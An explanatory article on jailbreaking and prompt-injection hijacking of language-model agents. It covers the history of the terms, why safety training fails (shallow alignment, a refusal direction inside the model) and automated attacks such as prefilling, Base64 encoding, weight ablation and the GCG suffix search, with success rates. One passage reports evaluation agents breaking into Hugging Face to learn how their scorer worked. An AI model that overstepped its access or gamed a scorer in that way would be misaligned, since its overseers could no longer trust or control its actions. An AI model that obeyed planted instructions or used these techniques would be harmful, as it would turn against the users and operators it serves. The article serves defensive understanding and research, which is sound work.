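# Jailbreaking and Hijacking of Language-Model Agents by Users and by Outside Attackers

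## What are jailbreaking and hijacking, and who does them to whom?

Jailbreaking and hijacking are ways of making an AI agent break the rules it should follow. In a jailbreak, someone, usually the agent's user, words a request so that the agent does something its safety rules forbid. In a hijack, someone who neither built the agent nor uses it plants text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent carries out that person's wishes against the user's interests. Both attacks can be written entirely in ordinary sentences, so people who can't program can attempt them. The two share many techniques, and specialists disagree over whether they are one problem or two.

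### What an agent is

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes how developers turn such a model into an assistant. They first train it further on examples of helpful answers. Then they have people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and they adjust the model towards the kind of answer preferred. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Developers usually also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

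The model has no memory of its own between steps. At each step it works only from the context window, which is all the text it reads at that step. In a commercial product, this text normally opens with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the company that runs the product. The conversation follows, along with any documents the software has fetched.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are other pieces of software such as a calculator, a search engine or a mail program. Programmers call such software by writing text in a fixed form, and a model can learn to do the same. When the model writes a tool call, the program around the model runs it and adds the result to the context window. The model then produces its next output from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

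Simon Willison, a software developer who has blogged about these attacks since 2022, says his favourite hypothetical target is a personal assistant with access to its user's email (*Prompt injection*, 2025). The user might ask it to find the latest message with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to her partner. At the first step, the context window holds the system prompt, a description of the mail tools and her request, and the model outputs a search. The surrounding program runs the search and pastes the airline's message into the window. At the second step, the model outputs a call to the mail tool with the flight number and the partner's address, and the program sends the mail.

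The user typed only one sentence, and the airline wrote most of what the model read at the second step. If a stranger's email had matched the search, its text would have entered the model's context window too.

Lazar (2024) judged that models did not yet plan well enough to run unsupervised when the stakes were high. Two years later, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on agents that split a goal into subtasks, keep notes between sessions and exchange messages with other agents. Each of these abilities adds text for the model to process, which gives an attacker another place to interfere. Unlike a chatbot, which fails by printing something it shouldn't, an agent may do damage through a tool call and still end with a polite, harmless message, so Mia and colleagues examine all of an agent's steps as well as its last reply.

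### Four parties and four cases

Four parties have a stake in what an agent does. The developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse to do for anyone. The operator builds a product on the model and writes the system prompt. The user gives the agent its tasks. An outsider is anyone else whose text the agent reads, such as the sender of an email, the author of a web page, or a reviewer on a shopping site. One organisation can hold two of these positions. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT.

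The parties differ in authority. The developer sets limits for everyone, the operator may tighten them for its own product, and the user gives instructions within those limits. An outsider has no authority over the agent, even when the agent needs to read the outsider's email to summarise it.

| Attacker | Whose rule the attack breaks | Who bears the harm | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The developer's safety rules | Third parties, and the developer's reputation | A user gets instructions for a weapon that the model normally refuses to give | Jailbreak |
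| User | The operator's system prompt | The operator | A customer makes a translation service print its confidential instructions | Direct prompt injection; also a jailbreak if the rule is a safety rule |
| Outsider | The user's instructions | The user | An email makes an assistant forward private messages to a stranger | Hijacking |
| Outsider | The user's instructions and the developer's safety rules | The user, and perhaps others | A web page makes a coding agent write and run malicious software that the model would refuse to write for its own user | Hijacking by means of a jailbreak |

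Newcomers tend to misjudge the third case. Forwarding an email is a normal task for a mail assistant, and no safety training teaches a model to refuse it. The act is harmful here because the wrong person asked for it. Willison warns that this limits the protection a company gets from a filter its vendor has trained on known jailbreaks. The filter may well stop a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a bedtime story. It can still let through an email with instructions for the assistant to look up the latest sales figures and send them to an unfamiliar address, because nothing in those instructions resembles a jailbreak.

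In the fourth case, the outsider must get the model to treat the planted text as an instruction and also to comply with an instruction it would normally refuse from anyone. Mia and colleagues help keep these two requirements apart by separating the route by which an attack enters (the user's message, a fetched document, stored memory, a tool's output, another agent) from its purpose (getting past a safety policy, redirecting the task, stealing data, triggering an unauthorised action). Any route can in principle serve any purpose. Their typical attacker controls user messages and outside content but cannot touch the system prompt, the model's parameters or the machines it runs on, which is roughly the position of an ordinary customer or a person with a website.

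A model can also follow a stray instruction that no attacker planted. Willison describes a question-answering demo that somebody built on the documentation of one of his programs. When a visitor asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search step had fetched a release note in which Willison had used a request to play a gerbil as sample input, and the model treated the sample as an instruction. He calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection. It was hardly a hijack, since nobody took control of anything, but an attacker could have used the same route.

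Neither term covers an agent that oversteps without being attacked. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR said in an August 2026 report that the agents seemed to have done this primarily to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Where the terms came from

The term "jailbreak" came to AI from consumer electronics. iPhone owners used it for removing Apple's built-in limits so that they could install software of their own choosing. That use may itself come from Unix-like computers, where a "jail" is a closed-off part of the system that a program is not meant to leave. The iPhone comparison fits the first row of the table well, since there too a user works around restrictions that the product's maker put in place.

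The term "prompt injection" is newer and has a different origin. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with prompts, published examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt, which the model did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain trick instructions and that the model must not follow them, but the model output the taunt again.

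The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed a name for it. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites with databases. A careless programmer builds a database command by gluing a visitor's input onto a fixed piece of code, and a visitor who types a fragment of code in place of a user name can have the database run it, even to the point of deleting a table. Companies were building products on GPT-3 in just this way, by gluing a customer's text onto a fixed prompt. (Willison made the term popular, though a Twitter user had written of "a prompt-injection attack" that May.)

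A public demonstration followed within days. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat its instructions, which told it to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. One got it to say "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". These strangers were, in effect, the bot's users, and they embarrassed its operator, the startup.

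*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), one of the first academic treatments, presented a framework for composing attacks on GPT-3 and studied two of them. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the task that the prompt sets, and in prompt leaking, the attacker gets the model to reveal the prompt. The paper found that simple handcrafted inputs were enough for these attacks, so an attacker didn't need much skill.

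"Hijacking" in this literature therefore meant something a user does. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)*, a paper on defending models, still used the word that way in 2025. It defines goal hijacking as a model pursuing a different goal from the one set by the system prompt because it follows the instructions in the user's input instead. In the paper's example, the system prompt asks the model to correct grammar, and the user's input gets it to express hatred of humans. In the table above, this counts as a user breaking an operator's rule.

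Outside attackers became part of the discussion in 2023, when Kai Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the system is likely to fetch it instead of typing it in. Willison (2024), in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, rated their paper the most thorough review of the subject he had seen. Their work shifted attention from the operator as victim to the user, and everyday use of the term "prompt injection" has shifted the same way. When OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, explained prompt injection as attackers hiding malicious instructions "in websites, emails, or other sources" and did not mention users who attack the product they are using.

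### One problem or two?

Several standard reference works treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST classed it as direct prompt injection in its January 2024 taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification. According to *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security, two lists that many companies work from do the same: the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks use crafted input to change a model's behaviour. Pillar Security objects that it hides differences that matter when choosing a product or designing controls.

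Writers who distinguish between jailbreaking and prompt injection disagree on the boundary. For Willison, prompt injection is an attack on an application that depends on combining the operator's trusted prompt with untrusted text from someone else, while jailbreaking attacks the safety features of the model itself. He concedes that the categories overlap. Many products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its restrictions on image generation, so a user can sometimes jailbreak a product by injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat the AI filters meant to catch injections.

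In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), Sander Schulhoff, who ran a large public competition in attacking models, describes how he changed his definitions of the two terms. When he wrote up the competition, he had found no agreed definitions and took jailbreaking to be the kind of prompt injection that violates a company's terms of service. After an online discussion that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake, he decided that prompt injection overrides the instructions of whoever built the application, while jailbreaking gets around a model's safety mechanisms where no such instructions are present. These definitions work for a bare chatbot but badly for an agent, because practically every agent has a system prompt and so, read strictly, could never be jailbroken.

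According to the 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises a user's input as an instruction from the system. That is a fair description of many attacks, but some use both disguises, and a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions hardly uses either.

Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past the model's or agent's explicit safety policy and brings about something that the policy prohibits. Their survey excludes injections that merely divert the agent from its authorised task. This definition can be checked against a written rule, but it makes the label depend on what somebody happened to write down. An email that makes an assistant forward private mail is a jailbreak if the operator's policy forbids sending mail on a stranger's orders, but not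 if the operator never thought to forbid it. The survey's total of 116 distinct jailbreak attacks therefore leaves out any hijack that only turns an agent to a different permitted task.

For agents, who attacks whom seems the better guide, because it determines which protections could work. Asking the user to confirm a risky action is pointless when the user is the attacker, but it can help when the attacker is an outsider, because the user is then the intended victim and has good reason to refuse. Willison adds that some people who want models without safety filters dismiss prompt injection because they think it is about censorship. But even someone who objects to every refusal does not want an assistant that sends password-reset emails to a thief.

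In March 2024 Willison thought injection was much more serious than jailbreaking. He expected jailbreaks mostly to produce embarrassing screenshots, and he knew of no crime that one had made possible. He was assessing systems that mainly produced text. Lazar pointed out the same year that safety training works especially well on text because raters judge exactly what the model produces. He added that there was no guarantee the training would carry over to systems that also act in the world.

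### Lazar's obstacle

Lazar also made hijacking central to the question of whether people could hand over their digital lives to agents at all. He imagined a "universal intermediary", an agent that sits between a person and all of her software and carries out the intentions she states. Everyone could have a digital butler, and nobody would need to know how to code. He wrote that language models' vulnerability to hijacking ruled out such agents "at present".

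Lazar argued that delegating to an agent creates a dilemma. Language models do not clearly distinguish commands from data, so anyone whose text reaches the context window may be able to direct the agent. The more a person delegates, the more harm a hijacked agent can do to her. An agent that sorts her email, for example, could forward all of it to a third party. She can protect herself by making the agent ask before it acts, but then she loses much of the benefit of having it. Lazar called this a deep problem and turned to the political question of who would control such intermediaries if engineers ever solved it.

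Lazar's dilemma soon failed as a forecast of what companies would sell. OpenAI released its agent browser in October 2025, while Stuckey was describing prompt injection as "a frontier, unsolved security problem". The dilemma has held up better as a judgement of what a careful person can delegate, though it is less strict than Lazar made it, since an agent can act freely on some tasks and stop to ask on others. Stuckey's advice to users was similar. He recommended giving the agent access to one's accounts only for narrowly defined actions on very trusted sites. He said that asking it to fill a shopping cart was generally safer than broadly asking it to review one's emails and take whatever action they needed, which is nearly the same task as Lazar's example.

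## Why can text override a language model's rules?

A language model's rules are either sentences in its context window or tendencies it learned in training. Text can override both kinds because anything else the model reads can change how much weight a rule carries. Hijacking is possible mainly because the model receives instructions and data in a single stream, which also lets users override an operator's system prompt. Jailbreaks of a developer's safety rules depend more on weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse. That training can conflict with the rest of a model's training, and it misses many kinds of input. In the models that researchers examined in 2024, it also affected mostly the opening words of an answer.

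### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. In a chat product, special tokens mark where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the model's answer should start. An email that an agent fetches goes into the same sequence. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats.

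The markers that show who sent each message are tokens, like the rest of the text. Training teaches a model to give more weight to text in certain positions, but nothing in the calculation stops an email from having the same effect as the user's words. The model has to infer how much authority a sentence has from its position, wording and surroundings.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists five boundaries between parties to a commercial AI service who have reason to distrust one another. One of these boundaries, within the context window, separates the operator's system prompt from the user's input, and the user's input from outside content. It is the only one of the five with no enforcement point in current models.

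A model can even misjudge which text is its own. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A later revision of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites a 2026 finding by Charles Ye and others that a model can mistake fake reasoning in a prompt for its own and continue from it.

Willison's comparison with SQL injection describes this attack well, but it suggests a remedy that doesn't exist for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. When a shop's website looks up a customer by name, for example, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately.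 The command's effect is fixed before the database fills the slot, so if a visitor types a command to delete a table, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

This remedy works no matter what the visitor types. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

A language model has no such slot. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, when the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. Software can put labels around the CV, but the labels are only more tokens. The model handles its task and the CV in one calculation, so it cannot settle the task before reading the CV. The CV also has to influence the answer for the model to assess it. A database only has to compare a name with other names, but a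 model has to interpret the candidate's sentences, and the attacker exploits that interpretation.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a misled model can do.

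Separating instructions from data would not stop every jailbreak. Users are allowed to give the model instructions, so when a user asks for a weapon recipe, the model is correct to interpret the request as an instruction. It fails by complying instead of refusing.

### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two aims against the third. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that a model learns its general abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than it learns refusals from, so it can understand kinds of requests that its safety training never covered.

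A model's rules can compete with its other training objectives, such as following instructions and producing likely text. Suppose a developer trains a model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user asks who the murderer is and tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to reveal the name. The opening is harmless, and the model's training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the promise, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, because in ordinary prose a name follows such a promise.

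Another user exploits what is called mismatched generalization by sending the same question in Morse code. The model learned Morse in its general training, but the refusals it was trained on were all replies to plain questions, so it decodes the message and names the murderer.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety tests and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to begin with an eager opening, 6% when told to begin with just "Hello!", and 3% with no attack. It answered 25% when given rules that banned common refusal words, and none when the rules were reversed to invite apologies. These controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered and not just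 the presence of extra text, though with 32 requests the difference between 22% and 6% is only five answers.

To test mismatched generalization, the researchers used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. With both the request and the reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode Base64 and mostly produced replies that the researchers could not classify. The more capable models were vulnerable to this attack because they could decode it.

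Combining methods worked much better than using them alone. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and at least one method worked for every request on each model. The researchers also tested 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three best methods succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Claude's results also show that training a model against one kind of attack does little to protect it from others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study, even when the underlying request was harmless, but other methods still worked.

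Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these causes a prominent hypothesis and said that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

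Coverage remains uneven in newer products. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. It often refused well-known jailbreak phrases, yet it gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 surveillance requests written plainly and without disguise. This shows that a model can learn to recognise well-known attacks without refusing the harmful requests behind them. The result can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails, because some of the requests could pass for ordinary technical work and the 55 were not a representative sample.

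The attackers in Wei's study were all chat users, but both causes probably contribute to hijacking as well. A command planted in an email looks like the instructions a model is trained to follow. A model that has learned to ignore such commands in emails may still obey one in a type of document that its training didn't include.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a likely reason why an eager opening is so effective. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole harmful answer is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token:

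P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor stays at 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets it past the first token, it is as likely to give the rest of the harmful answer as it would be without safety training. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and looked for it in Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models.

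The chat version of Llama-2 began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%. The base model already tended to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training could prevent many harmful answers just by making the apology likely.

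Next they fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base versions and compared the probabilities each assigned to every token. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Finally they wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer into the safety-trained model's reply, a method called prefilling. Llama-2 then produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases with five prefilled tokens and in 57.0% with 40.

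Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't write replies that begin to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. Later training scores the model's own answers, but once the model has learned to open with an apology, it rarely generates a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Their repair suggests that this cause can be at least partly removed. They trained Llama-2 further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer stops partway and turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that prefilled 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of usefulness. On one test set, the success rate of an attack that uses an automatically optimised string of text, a type of attack covered in the next section, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a further improvement from changing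 the order of training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. The models also resisted prefilling better.

Another revision is that a model still registers harm after it has begun a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer. The model's internal state at that marker clearly distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, and the distinction becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer, and without the marker it has little effect on what the model writes next.

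Reasoning models complicate the account because they write a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models on 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed far more often than answers that shared only the request, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

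They then looked at 32 requests for which the choice of reasoning largely decided the outcome. They cut each chain of reasoning off at successive sentences and had the model finish it afresh. The first sentence often determined whether a small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 would comply or refuse. For one request about identity theft, the model complied in all 15 trials when its reasoning opened by posing the crime as a problem to work out, and refused in all 15 when its reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking about the crime. In effect, the problem of shallow training had moved from the first words of the answer to the first words of the reasoning.

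OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B came to its decision more gradually. This may be because OpenAI had trained it to reason about written safety policies or because it is a larger model, but Yamaguchi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. They did not test leading commercial systems.

A stated refusal doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Hussain found that ChatGPT sometimes declined a request but still supplied detailed instructions or working code. The pattern Qi and colleagues saw in 2024, where an opening refusal kept the rest of the answer safe, does not hold for every later system.

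Shallow training explains jailbreaks. It also explains hijacks that require a jailbreak, such as a web page that gets a coding agent to write malware, but not hijacks that involve only permitted tasks, such as forwarding mail.

### One direction inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a change in the numbers has a direction in that space.

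To find the direction that matters for refusal, the researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at different layers and token positions, then chose the difference that worked best on a separate set of instructions. If r is that difference and r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, they could make two changes to an activation x:

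- erase the direction: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂
- add the direction: x′ = x + r

The researchers tried both changes on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without either change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction made them mostly comply, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that it could not provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

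Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can make the first change permanent. Arditi and colleagues estimated that this costs under $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, and the edited models performed about as well as before on most general tests. A customer who uses a closed model through a website cannot make this change, but the researchers also found a link to attacks that use only text. In one small model, a string of text that defeats refusal, when added to a harmful instruction, reduced activity along this direction to about the level of a harmless request. Some of the model's components had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. The researchers studied only one string in one model for this result and did not claim to explain such attacks in general.

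They also warned that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" and not for refusal itself. Later work supports this warning. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and others (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Wollschläger and others (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produces a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The word "single" in the 2024 title now looks too strong, although one direction may still be enough to switch much of the behaviour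 on or off.

Results for reasoning models vary. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), erasing one direction in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B gave a 91% attack success rate on harmful instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the method less reliable in the four reasoning models they tested than it had been in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

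*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on one small reasoning model. Altering the model's activations reversed its refusals in 39% of cases when the researchers left the original chain of thought in place, and in 70% when they deleted it. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under the altered activations, 94% of refusals were reversed. About half of this effect remained when the researchers kept the new chain of thought but stopped altering the activations. A written chain of thought can therefore sustain either a refusal or a decision to comply, and it gives attackers more text to influence.

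None of these experiments involved an outsider's instructions. A hijacked mail assistant may have an intact refusal direction that simply never becomes active.

### Is the weakness permanent?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Yotam Wolf and others, proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that keeps some probability in a model. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training makes the bad part unlikely but doesn't remove it. The prompt acts as evidence about which part is producing the text, and each sentence that is more typical of the bad part raises that part's odds. If those odds start at one in a million and every sentence doubles them, 20 sentences bring them to about even.

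The proof assumes that the two parts differ in a way an attacker can keep exploiting sentence after sentence, and that the prompt fits in the model's input. It shows that such a prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it with reasonable effort. It also covers only the model itself, so it does not rule out a separate filter that catches the prompt or the answer. The proof would not apply if a developer removed the behaviour completely.

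David C argues informally that prompt injection attacks may never be "totally mitigated" because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. That doesn't prove that a model couldn't learn the distinction, since models learn to tell French from English without anyone building the difference in. But being right nearly always is not enough for security. If each planted email has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Parameterised queries have no such error rate, and training a model to rank instructions by their source doesn't provide a comparable guarantee.

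Wei and colleagues make a narrower claim about the training methods of their time. They argue that larger models and more data would not by themselves resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. The method behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, rewarded a model for staying close to its original text-predicting version even during safety training. They also argue that scale would not close the gaps in coverage, because each new ability adds another way to phrase a request. They suggest teaching human values from the start of training and say that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Qi's repair fits this view, since better training made prefilling attacks much less successful, though some still succeeded.

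Jailbreaks and hijacks differ in whether a developer could remove the behaviour the attacker wants. A model might do without any knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, and most users would never notice. But a mail assistant has to be able to forward mail, so its developer cannot remove that ability to stop a hijacker from using it. Safety then depends on the assistant correctly judging who asked for the mail to be forwarded, or on another part of the system blocking the message.

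## How did research learn to break models automatically?

Researchers automated jailbreaking by turning it into a search. A program sends a model an input, measures how close the model came to complying, changes the input and tries again. The first methods needed a copy of the model to calculate which change would help most. Later methods needed only the model's replies, so they also worked on closed commercial products. These methods remain in use, but most published success rates come from models that developers have since replaced or from fairly small open-weight models, so the rates are a poor guide to current frontier systems.

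| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The parameters of the target or of a similar model | Calculates which tokens to swap |
| Attacker model | The target's replies | Uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure |
| Repeated sampling | The target's replies and many tries | Sends random variations of a request until one works |
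| Bandit selection | A stock of known jailbreaks, and replies from the target or a similar model | Learns which jailbreaks work most often |
| Reinforcement learning | Many replies and the means to train a model | Trains a model to write successful attacks |
| Data poisoning | A way to get documents into the training data | Plants a weakness during training |

Security researchers call an attack "white-box" if it requires access to the model's internals and "black-box" if it requires only replies.

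### From images to text

The earliest work was theoretical and concerned image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a tiny change to a picture can change the label a network gives it, contrary to a common assumption. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network's answer f(x + r) equal l, and they found such a change in every network they studied. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every picture an ostrich although the alterations were almost invisible.

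Random changes did much less damage than alterations found by search. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. The alterations found by search were about a sixteenth as strong, and they left no digit correctly classified.

Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were designed for, an effect called transfer. The share that transferred ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit classifiers and was highest between two nearly identical ones. Transfer lets an attacker develop an attack on a model they own and use it on one they cannot inspect.

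Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples work mainly because networks behave much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of average size 0.1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total, these small changes add up to 10. This explanation led to a fast way of generating adversarial examples. Training a network on them also reduced its errors on ordinary test pictures.

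Text is harder to search because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by 1%. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, worked around this with the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it. The gradient, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss L (a measure of how far the model is from the attacker's chosen output) changes as each number changes. If a token with embedding e is replaced by one with embedding e′, the loss changes by roughly:

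(e′ − e) · ∇L

The program calculates this estimate for the whole vocabulary, tests the most promising tokens and repeats the process. Wallace and colleagues used it to find universal triggers, short strings that produce the attacker's chosen output when added to any input of a given kind. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A trigger designed for a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also made a larger version produce racist text.

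Wallace and colleagues also put triggers into paragraphs that a question-answering model read for its answers. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer to nearly half of the questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". They pointed out that an attacker could do this by editing a web page, which is close to how outsiders now hijack agents. They also used triggers to study the models, and found shortcuts that the models had learned from flaws in their training data.

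### The suffix attack

By 2023 the leading chatbots refused openly harmful requests, and getting past the refusal took human ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wanted to know whether safety training would hold up against an automatic search. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually an unreadable string of 20 tokens. The search tries to minimise this loss:

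L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

The target is an agreeable opening that repeats the request. Suppose it has three tokens, and the model at first gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.6, each given the tokens before it. Their product is 0.006, and the loss is −ln 0.006, or about 5.1. If a better suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is 0.486, so the model would begin with the target opening nearly half the time, and the loss falls to about 0.72.

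The search needs to specify only the start of the answer, because models with shallow safety training tended to continue once they had begun by agreeing. The target also repeats the request to keep the model on the subject, since with only a word of agreement as the target, the search could succeed with a suffix that made the model agree to something harmless.

At each step, the program uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements for each of the 20 suffix tokens, 5,120 possible swaps in all. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Running the model is necessary because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Zou and colleagues repeated the step 500 times. To find a suffix that works for many requests, the program adds up their losses, and it adds a new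 request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones.

A suffix developed on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on 84% of those to Llama-2, which was more resistant. An older search method, which chose one token position in advance at each step, succeeded on 35% with Llama-2 using the same amount of compute.

Calculating gradients requires the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI keep secret. Zou and colleagues therefore developed suffixes on two open-weight model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial models. The last column of this table counts a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked.

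| Target | No attack | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained their model on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the two models unusually similar. Longer searching did not always help. In one run, transfer improved during the first half and then declined, apparently because the suffix became too closely fitted to the models used in the search.

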